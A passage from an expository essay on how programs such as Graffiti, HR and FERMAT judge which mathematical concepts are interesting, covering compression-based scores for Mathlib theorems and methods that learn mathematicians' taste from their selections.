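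Two other rules remove uninteresting conjectures. The beagle heuristic rejects conjectures whose two sides are too similar in meaning, such as the claim that an invariant is at most itself plus one. When Fajtlowicz has asked for conjectures about a particular type of graph, the echo heuristic rejects those that also hold for a wider type.

None of these rules refers to people's opinions, and the Dalmatian heuristic is a useful general test of whether a result adds anything to what a program already has. But it does not test whether the result is important. A new bound on an invariant that interests nobody passes as easily as a bound on the chromatic number. Fajtlowicz avoided this problem in Graffiti by giving it invariants that graph theorists already considered interesting. He also removed conjectures that he could easily prove and sent promising ones to specialists.

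This arrangement was productive. Colton and colleagues counted more than 60 papers investigating Graffiti's conjectures, and of the five discovery programs they surveyed, only Graffiti and their own program, HR, had contributed new mathematics. They attribute part of Graffiti's success to the fact that it conjectures bounds on invariants. Many invariants take a long time to compute, so a bound that is quick to compute saves time. Bounds would be useful to a machine for the same reason, but that would not help the machine choose which invariants to start with.

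### HR and the refactorable numbers

HR, named after G. H. Hardy and his collaborator Srinivasa Ramanujan, invents its own concepts and needs much less initial information than AM. In *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) often started it with only the whole numbers up to about 15, their divisors, and multiplication.

HR stores a concept as a table of examples. Its table for divisors includes the rows (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4), because 1, 2 and 4 are the divisors of 4. Production rules turn old tables into new ones. The "size" rule can count the divisors of each number. The "split" rule can then keep only the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

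HR can also combine two tables with its "compose" rule, which lets it pick out the numbers whose count of divisors is itself one of their divisors. HR's developers named these refactorable numbers. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and 6 divides 12. Ten is not, because it has four divisors and 4 does not divide 10. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* lists the first few as 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24.

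One concept can lead to around 20 others, and HR can also combine any two concepts, so it needs a way to choose which to develop. It scores each concept with a weighted sum of several measures and builds on those with the highest scores. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines its own versions of five of these measures. The table applies the paper's formulas to the refactorable numbers, for a program working with the numbers from 1 to 15. The program has 20 concepts, none of which has yet been built from the refactorables or has the same examples.

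| Measure | Formula | Refactorable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | examples ÷ (examples + non-examples) | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of construction steps | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, counting "size" and "compose" |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of entries in each example | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Productivity | concepts whose construction uses this one ÷ all concepts | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 |
| Novelty | concepts with the same examples ÷ all concepts | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 |

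The novelty formula, as printed, gives a low score to a concept with unusual examples. HR's own measure instead rewarded concepts that sort numbers in a way that had rarely come up in the program. HR's parsimony measure also differed slightly, since it gave higher scores to concepts with small tables.

A program can compute all five measures without information about people, but the formulas do not determine how much weight each should get, or even whether a high value is good. AM rated concepts with few examples as dull, while HR's parsimony measure favoured concepts with small tables. Colton and colleagues give the example of even primes. One program might rate the concept as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime, while another might rate it as dull because it has only one example. In HR, the user set the weights to suit the kind of concept he wanted.

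HR's developers judged its output largely by comparing it with the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which strongly favours primes and squares. In one ten-minute run, HR produced 233 sequences, of which 51 (22%) were already in the encyclopedia, including 14 of its 120 "core" sequences. HR produced 40 of the 51 in the first minute, when its definitions were still short. Colton and colleagues concluded that less complex concepts are often more interesting. Their evidence is that people had catalogued more of the simpler concepts, but that might also be because people find simple definitions sooner.

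HR's developers explain that it rediscovered so much because they had derived its production rules by studying the kinds of concepts that occur in mathematics. Human mathematics had already shaped HR's operations, so the overlap with the encyclopedia is not independent evidence that a machine would arrive at human concepts.

HR could also filter its results by the encyclopedia's "nice" label, relying directly on people's opinions about which sequences are appealing. When it searched for sequences contained in one of its inventions, the numbers with a square number of divisors, it returned 3,605 candidates. Keeping only the "nice" ones left 34. One of these consists of the numbers whose divisors multiply to the square of the number, such as 6, since 1 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. All of these numbers belong to HR's sequence, because 1 has one divisor and the rest have exactly four.

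The refactorable numbers are a better case for HR, although people also contributed to their success. When Colton first saw the sequence, he did not know how HR had defined it. He thought it looked interesting because it mixed odd and even numbers and had no obvious pattern. He looked it up in the encyclopedia, found that it was missing, and began proving theorems about it. One is that every odd refactorable number is a square. An odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number, whose number of divisors is itself a divisor, must have an odd number of them. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to the number, such as 3 and 5 for 15, so the total is odd only when one divisor is paired with itself, which happens only in squares.

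Colton later learned that two mathematicians, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper, had defined the same numbers in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". HR was not the first to find the concept, but it had done so without their paper, and they had become interested in it independently of Colton. According to MathWorld, Zelinsky proved Colton's conjecture that no three consecutive whole numbers are all refactorable. A simple search had reached a concept that mathematicians found worth studying, using a formula that contained nothing about mathematicians. But one success among hundreds of sequences doesn't show that HR's scores could have identified the concept as special, since Colton was the one who noticed it.

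### FERMAT and a search for the score itself

Tsoukalas and colleagues automated the design of the scoring formula, which had been the programmer's job. They built FERMAT, an environment where programs can explore mathematics, and EvoAbstract, a method that searches for the interestingness measure that works best in FERMAT.

FERMAT represents a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that show how the program made each one. In one set-up it starts with only zero, equality and the successor function, which adds one to a number. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Setting both inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring, a step AM could also take. FERMAT has nine production rules for definitions and four for conjectures. It passes the conjectures to Z3, an automated theorem prover, which has two seconds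 to settle each one.

In FERMAT, an interestingness measure is a short program I(m, S) that scores an item m in a theory S. At every step, FERMAT scores all its definitions and selects a few, favouring those with high scores. It then lists the actions that would build on them, tries a random sample, scores the results with the same measure, and uses those scores to choose one action.

To compare measures, the researchers needed an outside standard. They drew up a list E of target concepts, conjectures and theorems, 180 of them in number theory. The reward R is 1 whenever an action produces an item on the list and 0 otherwise. The search then looks for the measure with the highest expected total reward:

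I* = arg max over I of E[Σ γ^t R(S_t, a_t)]

The E before the bracket means the average over many runs, S_t and a_t are the theory and the action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later discoveries count for less.

EvoAbstract runs this search as a kind of evolution. It gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, some measures that have earned high rewards and prompts it to write a better one. FERMAT tests each new measure in 16 runs, and the successful ones become examples for later rounds. Four populations of measures develop separately over 64 rounds. Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from the best measures so that later ones can reuse them. An earlier method, FunSearch, works in nearly the same way but doesn't extract code for reuse.

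The next table gives the average number of targets each measure found in a 60-second run. The second starting set already includes addition, multiplication and divisibility.

| How FERMAT scores items | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 |
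| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 |
| Equal mixture of HR measures | 6.57 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4o in one attempt, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 |
| GPT-4o, best of the 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 |

Comprehensibility, which gives shorter constructions higher scores, did much better than any other measure from HR. Combining it in equal parts with the others gave worse results than using it alone. Novelty did about as well as chance, but if the researchers ran the formula as they printed it, they were not testing HR's original version, so this result does not count against that version.

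The evolved measures did best. From the smaller starting set they beat comprehensibility by only two targets, but from basic arithmetic they found nearly three times as many targets as comprehensibility did. They led the program to powers and prime numbers, and from the smaller set to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. The difference between EvoAbstract and FunSearch is too small to matter, because EvoAbstract's four runs from basic arithmetic varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5. In a finite field, here a number system with 27 elements, the evolved measures also roughly doubled comprehensibility's score.

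Even 24 targets is only 13% of the list, and some targets are different constructions of the same idea, such as evenness defined as being divisible by two or as being double another number. FERMAT found few of the conjectures on the list. Many other targets depend on primes, but by the time a run reached primes, the theory was so large that useful actions involving them were hard to find. The best measures also scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

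GPT-4o's results bear on whether a model of mathematicians is enough for good taste. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the researchers asked it for measures that would favour concepts mathematicians would find interesting. Yet on average its measures were only slightly better than random choice. Many of them rewarded items with long constructions and many links. Newer items tend to have longer constructions and more links, so the discovery program built increasingly convoluted concepts and moved away from the targets. A newer model might do better, but GPT-4o's failure suggests that knowing what mathematicians like is different from being able to express it as a formula over the features of a network.

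### Whether the evolved score contains a human model

Human choices shape FERMAT most directly through its reward. Tsoukalas and colleagues took most of their number-theory targets from *104 Number Theory Problems*, a book of problems selected for teaching and based on the training of the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and added a few famous conjectures. The search optimises agreement with this list, so a run earns nothing for any other discovery, however good. If refactorable numbers had not been on the list, FERMAT would have earned no reward for inventing them.

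A defender of the system can reply that the evolved measure uses only features of the theory, not the list. These features include how many examples an item has, how many steps it took to build and how many other items use it. The best EvoAbstract program for the smaller starting set is a weighted sum of ten such quantities. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to the number of items that led to the item being scored plus the number that came from it, divided by the size of the theory. The program would work the same on a computer that held no information about people.

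The reply correctly describes the measure's inputs but leaves out how its weights were chosen. The search kept whichever programs reached the textbook's concepts, so a different list of concepts might have produced different weights. The weights are an implicit human model in the sense that they contain some information, though not much, about what textbook authors choose to teach. Ten weights and a few short formulas are too small to hold facts about who mathematicians are or what else they want, and it would be difficult to reconstruct even the list of target concepts from them. The language model that wrote the formulas contains far more information about people, but the finished measure works without that model.

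This is fairly encouraging for someone hoping to build a mathematics-only system. Developers could use human judgments to find a measure, inspect its code, and give the system only that code. They could not inspect a language-model judge in the same way, because its judgments depend on billions of parameters. But the approach has so far worked only on elementary mathematics, and a measure that could guide research might have to be a much longer program.

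It is less clear whether the evolved measures capture something about good mathematics or something about the book. Comprehensibility offers some support for the first possibility, because it was not tuned to the targets but still found nearly twice as many of them as random choice did from the smaller starting set. This might be because human mathematics favours concepts with short definitions. However, an introductory textbook contains mostly elementary concepts, close to FERMAT's starting point, so a preference for short constructions would do well on this list even if advanced mathematics did not favour them.

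The production rules complicate the question further, because FERMAT's are based on HR's, which came from a study of existing mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues also made sure that the rules could reach every target. A measure can only be used to choose among the concepts that the rules make available. The researchers acknowledge that inventing the rules automatically remains an open problem.

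They also tested each measure with the same starting set and targets used to evolve it. One further test would be to evolve a measure on number theory and then run it, unchanged, in a distant area of mathematics. If it still found concepts that specialists in that area value, the textbook's particular choices would be a poor explanation for its success. Another would be to replace the textbook with a reward defined without reference to people, such as how much a concept shortens other definitions and proofs, and see whether the search still finds primes.

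## Compression as a measure of interest that mentions no people

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that can be shortened enormously by nested definitions, each building on earlier ones. This gives a reason to expect that a program rewarded for shortening definitions and proofs would produce something like human mathematics. If they are right, a machine could look for the mathematics people value by measuring how well it compresses.

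### How names shorten numbers

The starting example is the ordinary way of writing numbers. If 1 is the only symbol and a number is a row of 1s, 999 takes 999 symbols. If ten and a hundred also have names, 999 becomes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. That takes 27 symbols, the most that any number up to 999 needs. Each further name, for the next power of ten, adds nine symbols to the worst case but multiplies the range by ten. With five names, from ten to a hundred thousand, 999,999 takes only 54 symbols.

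More names allow shorter expressions. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so anyone who named all the squares could write any number with four symbols or fewer. For example, 999 is 961 + 36 + 1 + 1. But writing the numbers up to 999 this way takes 30 new names, compared with two for place notation. Aksenov and colleagues think human mathematics is closer to place notation, because people can remember only a limited number of definitions and need each one to save them a lot of writing.

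### Why most strings cannot be shortened

Aksenov and colleagues compare two models of mathematics as strings of symbols. In the commuting model, only the number of each symbol matters, so ab and ba are the same string, and two symbols give 101 different strings of length 100. In the non-commuting model, ab and ba differ, and two symbols give 2^100 strings of that length, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

Names help much less in the non-commuting model. Adding a thousand names for useful strings gives 1,002 symbols, which make about 1.02 × 10^30 expressions of ten symbols. That is fewer than the number of strings of length 100, so some of those strings will need more than ten symbols, whichever names are added. Shortening every string of length 100 to five symbols would take about a million names.

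They prove general versions of both results. When symbols commute, the range of strings within reach grows exponentially with the number of symbols used, even if the number of names grows as slowly as in place notation. When symbols do not commute, even a much faster-growing set of names shortens the hardest strings only by a constant factor. Shortening them substantially more takes exponentially many names, far more than anyone could remember.

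Aksenov and colleagues use the non-commuting model for formal mathematics as a whole and the commuting model for human mathematics. The distinction concerns how fast the number of different expressions grows with length, not whether mathematicians can reorder the steps of a proof. Order matters in formal proofs, but some order-sensitive systems grow slowly enough to compress as well as the commuting model does.

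Their argument that much of formal mathematics resists compression is theoretical. The example is again long, patternless logical formulas. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments of true and false, and experts believe that proving none of them satisfies it typically takes about as long as checking them all. If so, no system of definitions can shorten the proof to a manageable length.

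### What Mathlib looks like when expanded

To test the thesis on human mathematics, Aksenov and colleagues analysed the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which had 463,719 definitions, theorems and other elements. They measured each element in three ways. Its expanded length is the number of symbols it contains after every name has been replaced with its definition, until only Lean's basic terms remain. Its written length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its Lean source, including any proof. Its depth is the number of layers of definitions between it and the basic terms.

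Expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, while the median written length stays at about 50 to 120 tokens up to a depth of 300. The longest element when expanded is a theorem in algebraic geometry, at about 10^104 symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues put its proof at about 600 lines as written.

The table compares these results with what each model predicts for its named strings.

| Model | Expanded length as depth increases | Written length as depth increases |
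|---|---|---|
| Commuting, names for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | Grows by a constant factor per layer | Flat |
| Commuting, names for all squares | Grows by a constant factor per layer | Flat |
| Commuting, names only for 10, 10^10, 10^100 and so on | Grows doubly exponentially | Grows doubly exponentially |
| Non-commuting, relatively few names | Almost no nesting | Almost no nesting |
| Non-commuting, exponentially many names | Grows by a constant factor per layer | Grows with the square of depth |
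| Mathlib | Roughly doubles per layer | About flat |

Place notation and squares both match Mathlib, but Aksenov and colleagues prefer place notation because it needs far fewer names. Place notation fits another measurement less well. In Mathlib, each extra token of written length is associated with about 32% more expanded length, whereas in place notation all the names have equally long definitions. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes elements that behave like the named number 1,000 with others that behave like ordinary numbers such as 999.

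The test rules out less than the table suggests. In the non-commuting model with few names, the names fail to nest only if they are scattered among the strings without a pattern. Someone who named ab, then abab, then abababab would get short definitions of constant length, while the length of the string written out in full would double at every layer, as in Mathlib. So the measurements are good evidence that Mathlib consists of deeply nested definitions, but weaker evidence about how fast human mathematics as a whole grows. They also lack a comparison group, such as a library of correct but pointless theorems.

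Part of the pattern comes from Lean. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) describes how Lean's tools affect the recorded dependencies between results. In one example, the record for a few formalised lemmas includes basic operations on lists and numbers that were absent from the human plan for the proof. Aksenov and colleagues avoided one such distortion by measuring written length in tokens, because a single Lean command can automatically generate many references.

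### Scoring a theorem by compression

Aksenov and colleagues turn the thesis into two scores for a single element u. Reductive compression measures how much the existing definitions shorten it:

T0(u) = (expanded length of statement + expanded length of proof) ÷ (written length of statement + written length of proof)

Deductive compression measures how much proof a short statement stands for:

I0(u) = written length of proof ÷ written length of statement

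Suppose a theorem has a statement of 20 tokens and a proof of 600, which together expand to 10^12 symbols. Its deductive compression is 600 ÷ 20 = 30, and its reductive compression is 10^12 ÷ 620, or about 1.6 billion. For a definition, the defining expression takes the place of the proof. Some elements, such as Lean's basic terms and declarations of new structures, have neither a proof nor a defining expression, so their deductive compression is zero. The declarations can still have high reductive compression.

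Padding a proof to twice its length doubles the deductive score. Barkeshli and colleagues propose a similar ratio, called efficiency, that uses the least complex proof available. This removes the reward for padding, but nobody can compute the least complex proof in general, so in practice efficiency depends on which proofs a program has had time to find.

Both scores also ignore whether anything else uses the theorem. Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest adapting PageRank, the Google algorithm that ranks web pages by how often someone clicking links at random would visit them. In their version, a walker moves at random through Mathlib. With probability α it moves from an element to something that element refers to. Otherwise it jumps to any element in the library, favouring those with high compression. The probability of moving from u to v is

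P(v, u) = α × w(u, v) ÷ W(u) + (1 − α) × J0(v) ÷ Z

Here w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, and W(u) is the total number of references in u. J0 is a weighted average of the two compression scores after rescaling, and Z is the sum of J0 over the library. If a proof uses one lemma three times and another once, and α is 0.8, the walker follows a reference to the first lemma with probability 0.6 and to the second with probability 0.2. An element's final score, I1, is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

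None of these formulas refers to people. But Aksenov and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments of interest, and left that as an open question.

### Compressible mathematics that is dull

Dull mathematics that compresses extremely well is easy to construct. For any theorem A, let A1 be "A and A", A2 be "A1 and A1", and so on. Each definition is three tokens long but doubles the expanded length, so after 300 layers the result stands for about 2 × 10^90 copies of A. This construction shows both patterns in the table's last row and has enormous reductive compression, although it contains nothing beyond A.

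Mathlib has milder cases, such as the theorem that zero is infinitely small in the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely small numbers. The theorem is eight tokens long and expands to 3.6 × 10^31 symbols, so its reductive compression is about 4.5 × 10^30. The score is this high because the definition of the hyperreals is elaborate, and the theorem makes hardly anything else shorter.

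Aksenov and colleagues recognise that such elements contribute little, unlike the filter, a concept that unifies many separate theorems about limits. They want to identify the names responsible for most of Mathlib's compression, its equivalents of 10 and 100, and they consider this a central unsolved problem. Keeping the definitions and discarding the theorems did not work, because the definitions alone provided little compression.

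Deductive compression has a different weakness in that it can give huge scores to theorems few people would care about. One example is the theorem that a given system of axioms has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement can be short, because some gigantic values of k have very brief descriptions. But the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, for sufficiently rich systems, any proof of it needs at least about √k symbols, whatever definitions one uses. If k is 10^100, the proof has roughly 10^50 symbols or more, which gives the theorem a huge score. The result for one particular k is still of little interest, because there is a nearly identical theorem for every other k.

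A theorem's similarity to many others could itself count against it. Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, imagines mathematics as a network of theorems linked by proofs. He calls a theorem boring if many others are very much like it, powerful if it makes the proofs of many others substantially shorter, and deep if it connects distant parts of the network. These definitions do not mention people either, and the definition of boring would exclude Pudlák's examples, provided someone could specify how alike two theorems must be.

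The random walk would lower the scores of results that nothing else uses, including the top of the tower. But it jumps more often to elements with higher compression, and reductive compression varies across Mathlib by dozens of orders of magnitude. Without drastic rescaling, almost every jump would land on a few elements with extreme scores. Aksenov and colleagues foresee this problem and expect the walk to need careful tuning.

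### Rewarding the whole library

Another way to exclude the tower is to score a theorem by what it adds to a library. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) seeks a training objective that does not require people to label theorems as interesting. It proposes that a good library is small but puts many provable statements within, say, k steps of deduction. A new theorem is useful if it brings many more statements within k steps, relative to the space it takes up.

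Measuring interest by compression prevents some obvious tricks. Joining all the theorems in a library into one does not compress the library, because the combined theorem is about as long as the separate ones together. An ugly variant of a known theorem does not belong in the library if it is no shorter than the original and no better at proving other results.

Nearly all provable statements are dull, and any ten theorems lead to the same immense number of conjunctions, so a plain count would barely distinguish a good library from a bad one. Some statements therefore have to count more than others. Bengio and Whitammer also consider a related measure, how well a library teaches a learner to guess whether unseen statements are provable. To estimate it, they suggest using a part of Mathlib that the learner has not seen, or statements selected for their teaching value or their difficulty for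 people. Either choice would bring human selection back into the objective. They also think it would probably be efficient to train the system first on theorems that people find interesting.

Scores for definitions have the same problem. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a formula from research on automatic programming, in which the utility of a definition A for a body of work P is

U(A) = cost of P − cost of A − cost of P rewritten using A

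Suppose we measure length in words, and P contains the phrase "whole number with exactly two divisors" 100 times. Replacing the six-word phrase with "prime" saves 500 words and the definition adds seven, so the utility is 493. If "whole number with exactly seven divisors" occurs once, giving it a one-word name saves five words and adds seven, for a utility of −2. The formula gives primes a higher utility without referring to mathematicians, but only because primes appear so often in P. If people wrote P, primes may appear often partly because those people were interested in them.

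Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that their full objective takes too much computation to evaluate, and suggest approximations such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem. This count depends on the library in the same way. A system that wrote its own library from scratch would not rely on people's preferences, but it would need some other reason to explore one area before another.

### Wolfram's test on the laws of logic

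One possible method is to start with short statements and keep those that do not follow from shorter ones. Wolfram tried this on basic logic. He listed theorems in order of increasing complexity and highlighted the 14 that typical textbooks name, including the law that "p and p" is equivalent to p, and de Morgan's law, which relates "and" to "or". He then checked which theorems did not follow from earlier ones.

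The theorems that did not follow from earlier ones were almost exactly the laws that textbooks name. The last two named laws are at positions 2,813 and 2,814 in the list, and only 13 theorems up to that point did not follow from earlier ones. Textbooks name all 13. The only other named law, the second distributive law, does follow from earlier theorems, but only by a long proof. Wolfram concluded that history alone did not determine which laws were named.

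This is the closest match between a formula and human selection in any of these proposals, though the task was easy. Textbooks probably name these laws partly because students can derive the rest of basic logic from them, and Wolfram's criterion also adds theorems until the rest follow. The result also depends on vocabulary. When he rewrote logic using only Nand, which is false only when both inputs are true, the list and its highlights changed. He thought the new selection agreed fairly well with what a person might choose, but there was no tradition of named Nand laws to check it against.

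The criterion also selects nothing beyond a certain point. In the Nand version it selects six theorems, the last at position 539. Every other theorem follows from those six, so nothing later in the list can qualify. Wolfram points out that the same will happen in any subject with finitely many axioms, which would imply that nothing is interesting once the axioms are known. He suggests also counting theorems that follow from simpler ones only by a long proof. But he argues that almost every area of mathematics has short theorems that have only long proofs, so the looser criterion would readmit results like Pudlák's.

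More than twenty years later, in the 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram doubted that any such criterion could work in general. He repeated the finding about logic but held that nothing is interesting in the abstract, before people have chosen which directions to pursue. He added that an AI with a good knowledge of human psychology could not reliably choose for us, because we cannot know what we will like until we reach it. His finding and his doubt are compatible if basic logic is a special case, small enough that a few laws cover all of it. Number theory is not like that, and Wolfram's test does not show whether a similar rule would work there.

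### Interest as progress in compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, relates interest to what an observer is still learning. He calls something beautiful to an observer if it has a short description given what the observer already knows. It is interesting while that description is getting shorter. In symbols, if B(D, O(t)) is the beauty of data D for observer O at time t, its interestingness is proportional to the rate of change:

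I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

For example, an observer might at first need 1,000 bits to store a table of numbers, then notice a rule behind the table and need only 200. The reward is the 800 bits saved, and once the observer knows the rule, the table gives no further reward. A dark room is boring because it is already completely predictable, and a screen of random noise is boring because it has no rule to learn.

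This excludes both kinds of dull mathematics. Anyone who has seen A1, A2 and A3 can predict the rest of the tower, so further layers bring no progress. Patternless logical formulas, like noise, bring none either. Bengio and Whitammer reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, suggesting that useful theorems tend to be surprising. A proof provides one bit of information if the learner gave the theorem a 50% chance of being true, and about ten bits if the learner gave it one chance in a thousand.

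Schmidhuber's account of beauty is less convincing. His example is that mathematicians find short proofs beautiful, but in Inglis and Aberdein's survey, ratings of proofs as "beautiful" and "simple" were almost uncorrelated. The stronger correlation between "beautiful" and "enlightening" fits his account of interest better, because an enlightening proof presumably lets readers see order they had missed.

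His measure refers to an observer, who need not be human. A machine could be its own observer and pursue whatever improved its compression fastest, with no information about people. But its interests would depend on what it already knew and how it learned. A theorem that surprised every mathematician might be routine for the machine, and the machine might spend years on regularities that no mathematician would notice. To predict what interests mathematicians, it would have to model them as observers, including what they already know.

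### Whether any reasoner would compress the same mathematics

People wrote Mathlib, so its structure may reflect their habits. Programmers generally prefer many short pieces of code to a few long ones, and a large software library built that way would probably also have flat written lengths and rapidly growing expanded lengths. Aksenov and colleagues accept that contributors' choices partly shape Mathlib, and say the flat lengths are unsurprising because they tend to break up long definitions.

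The best reply is that any reasoner with limited time and memory has to work this way. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that even AI agents a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs as long as the longest in Mathlib once expanded. A machine that read a billion billion symbols a second would need about 3 × 10^78 years to read 10^104 of them. It must therefore use definitions and lemmas, and it can make progress only in areas where they help.

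Automated provers offer some support for this reply. In an experiment Wolfram reports, the program Waldmeister proved 582 equivalences about Nand from each of eight sets of axioms. Where the axioms did not include the commutative law, which allows swapping the two inputs, most proofs used it as a lemma. From one set of axioms, proving the law took 119 steps. The Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* describes a similar pattern in a proof generated without human guidance, where many lemmas depended on a few pivotal ones. So reusable results can emerge without anyone asking for them, and one such result here was a law that textbooks name. But this was elementary logic, which has few useful lemmas to find.

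The need to compress does not determine which names a reasoner will choose. Place notation shortens numbers well, and it works in any base. Base two would need nine names to cover the numbers up to 999, and writing 999 would take eight symbols. People probably settled on base ten because they have ten fingers. A machine with a large memory might name every square and write any number with at most four symbols. Human mathematics may likewise be one compressible region among many, and historical accident may partly explain why people work in it.

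If so, a mathematics-only system that sought compression would avoid most uninteresting formal mathematics but could still end up far from anything people value. Barkeshli and colleagues write that if no property of formal mathematics distinguishes the human part from the rest, AIs "must first understand us" to discover mathematics, and that to understand us fully they would need to grow up in our physical world.

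Limiting a machine's working memory may be a simpler way to bring it closer to human mathematics. Bengio and Whitammer think people form abstractions partly because they can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. They suggest testing whether a similar limit would help an AI, by letting each step of deduction combine only a few earlier statements. Such a limit might favour definitions that people would also find useful. It would build a fact about human minds into the system, but a single number for the size of working memory contains almost no information about what people want.

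## Learning interest from what mathematicians single out

Aksenov and colleagues proposed scoring theorems by compression but left open whether the scores agree with what mathematicians find interesting. Mathematicians have already left a large record of their opinions by marking the main results in files, compiling lists of famous theorems, and choosing which results to state in a paper's introduction. Gangloff uses these choices to test existing interestingness measures and to learn a better one. A program that learns this way needs information about people from the start. How much it needs depends on whether mathematicians share one taste and how much of that taste can be inferred from the theorems alone.

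### A weighted score

In this approach, an evaluator is anyone who selects theorems, such as one author, the curators of a list or a whole subfield. An evaluator c has a score for each theorem x:

I_c(x) = w_1 × φ_1(x) + w_2 × φ_2(x) + ... + w_K × φ_K(x)

Each φ is a feature, such as the length of the proof, and each w is the weight that c gives it. Features are percentiles within a subfield, so an algebraic proof counts as long only if it is long for algebra. Suppose c gives a weight of 2 to the depth of a proof and −1 to the length of the statement. A theorem at the 90th percentile for depth and the 40th for length scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4, while one at the 50th percentile for both scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

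Evaluators record only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a theorem went on a list, and not the scores themselves. Gangloff assumes that the higher an evaluator's score for a theorem, the more likely the evaluator is to single it out. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can then find the weights that best separate the chosen theorems from the others.

Each evaluator c has weights w_c = w_0 + δ_c, where w_0 is the average of all the evaluators' weights and δ_c is c's deviation from it. A program can learn one taste for all evaluators if the deviations are small, but if they are large, it needs information about whose taste it is trying to match.

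### What people single out in Mathlib

Mathlib contains three records of which theorems mathematicians single out. The people who write its files list each file's main results at the top, 3,205 theorems in all. Curators maintain four lists that link to 414 theorems. One of these lists covers 100 famous theorems that people use to compare proof assistants. The documentation refers to 1,684 theorems by name, including Fermat's little theorem. Each record covers a small fraction of the 237,115 theorems in the analysis, and for any two records, at most about 10% of the theorems in either one are in both.

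The program uses 15 features, all available as soon as someone has proved the theorem. Most describe the theorem's structure. Height, for example, is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Another feature measures how evenly the theorem's ingredients are spread over subfields. It is 0 if the ingredients all come from one subfield, 1 if they come equally from two, and 2 if they come equally from four. Six features rely on language models, including one that measures how unlikely the statement is according to a model that isn't given the theorem's name.

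The table below gives AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a theorem the evaluator singled out above one the evaluator did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
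| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The ratio in the top row is nearly the same as deductive compression, except that it measures length in Lean's internal terms and not in written tokens. It predicts mathematicians' choices moderately well, but the 15 features together do much better. Use by later theorems, which includes a plain version of PageRank, does worst. Adding it to the 15 features changes the AUROCs by at most 0.003, which counts against the idea that a theorem is interesting because many others refer to it. (Definitions are different, and later use predicts which of them people single out better than anything else does.)

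The judge, a 2024 model called Qwen2.5-32B, was prompted to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider each result, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. It did better when it could also see the proof. With the proof, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly matched the features on main results and named results and beat them on curated lists, by 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. This is knowledge about mathematicians that can't be obtained by measuring a theorem.

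Some of the features carry information of the same kind. A statement's familiarity to a general language model, used alone, gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for curated lists and named results. That is nearly as good as height, although for main results it is no better than chance. A statement is familiar to a language model if it resembles what people have written, so a system without human text could compute height but not familiarity.

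Part of the success comes from easy comparisons, since Mathlib contains many small lemmas that a program can safely rank below a main result. When Gangloff paired the singled-out theorems with lemmas from the same file, mostly of similar size, the features ranked the singled-out theorem higher in only 59% to 62% of pairs, and the judge did so in 65%.

### One taste or several

The framework also gives a way to measure how much evaluators have in common. The share s_c is the fraction of c's above-chance signal that survives when the program replaces c's own weights with the shared ones:

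s_c = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC with c's own weights − 0.5)

For main results, the shared weights score 0.758 and the evaluator's own weights score 0.783. The shared weights therefore achieve 91% of the own weights' gain over 0.5, or (0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5). The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results.

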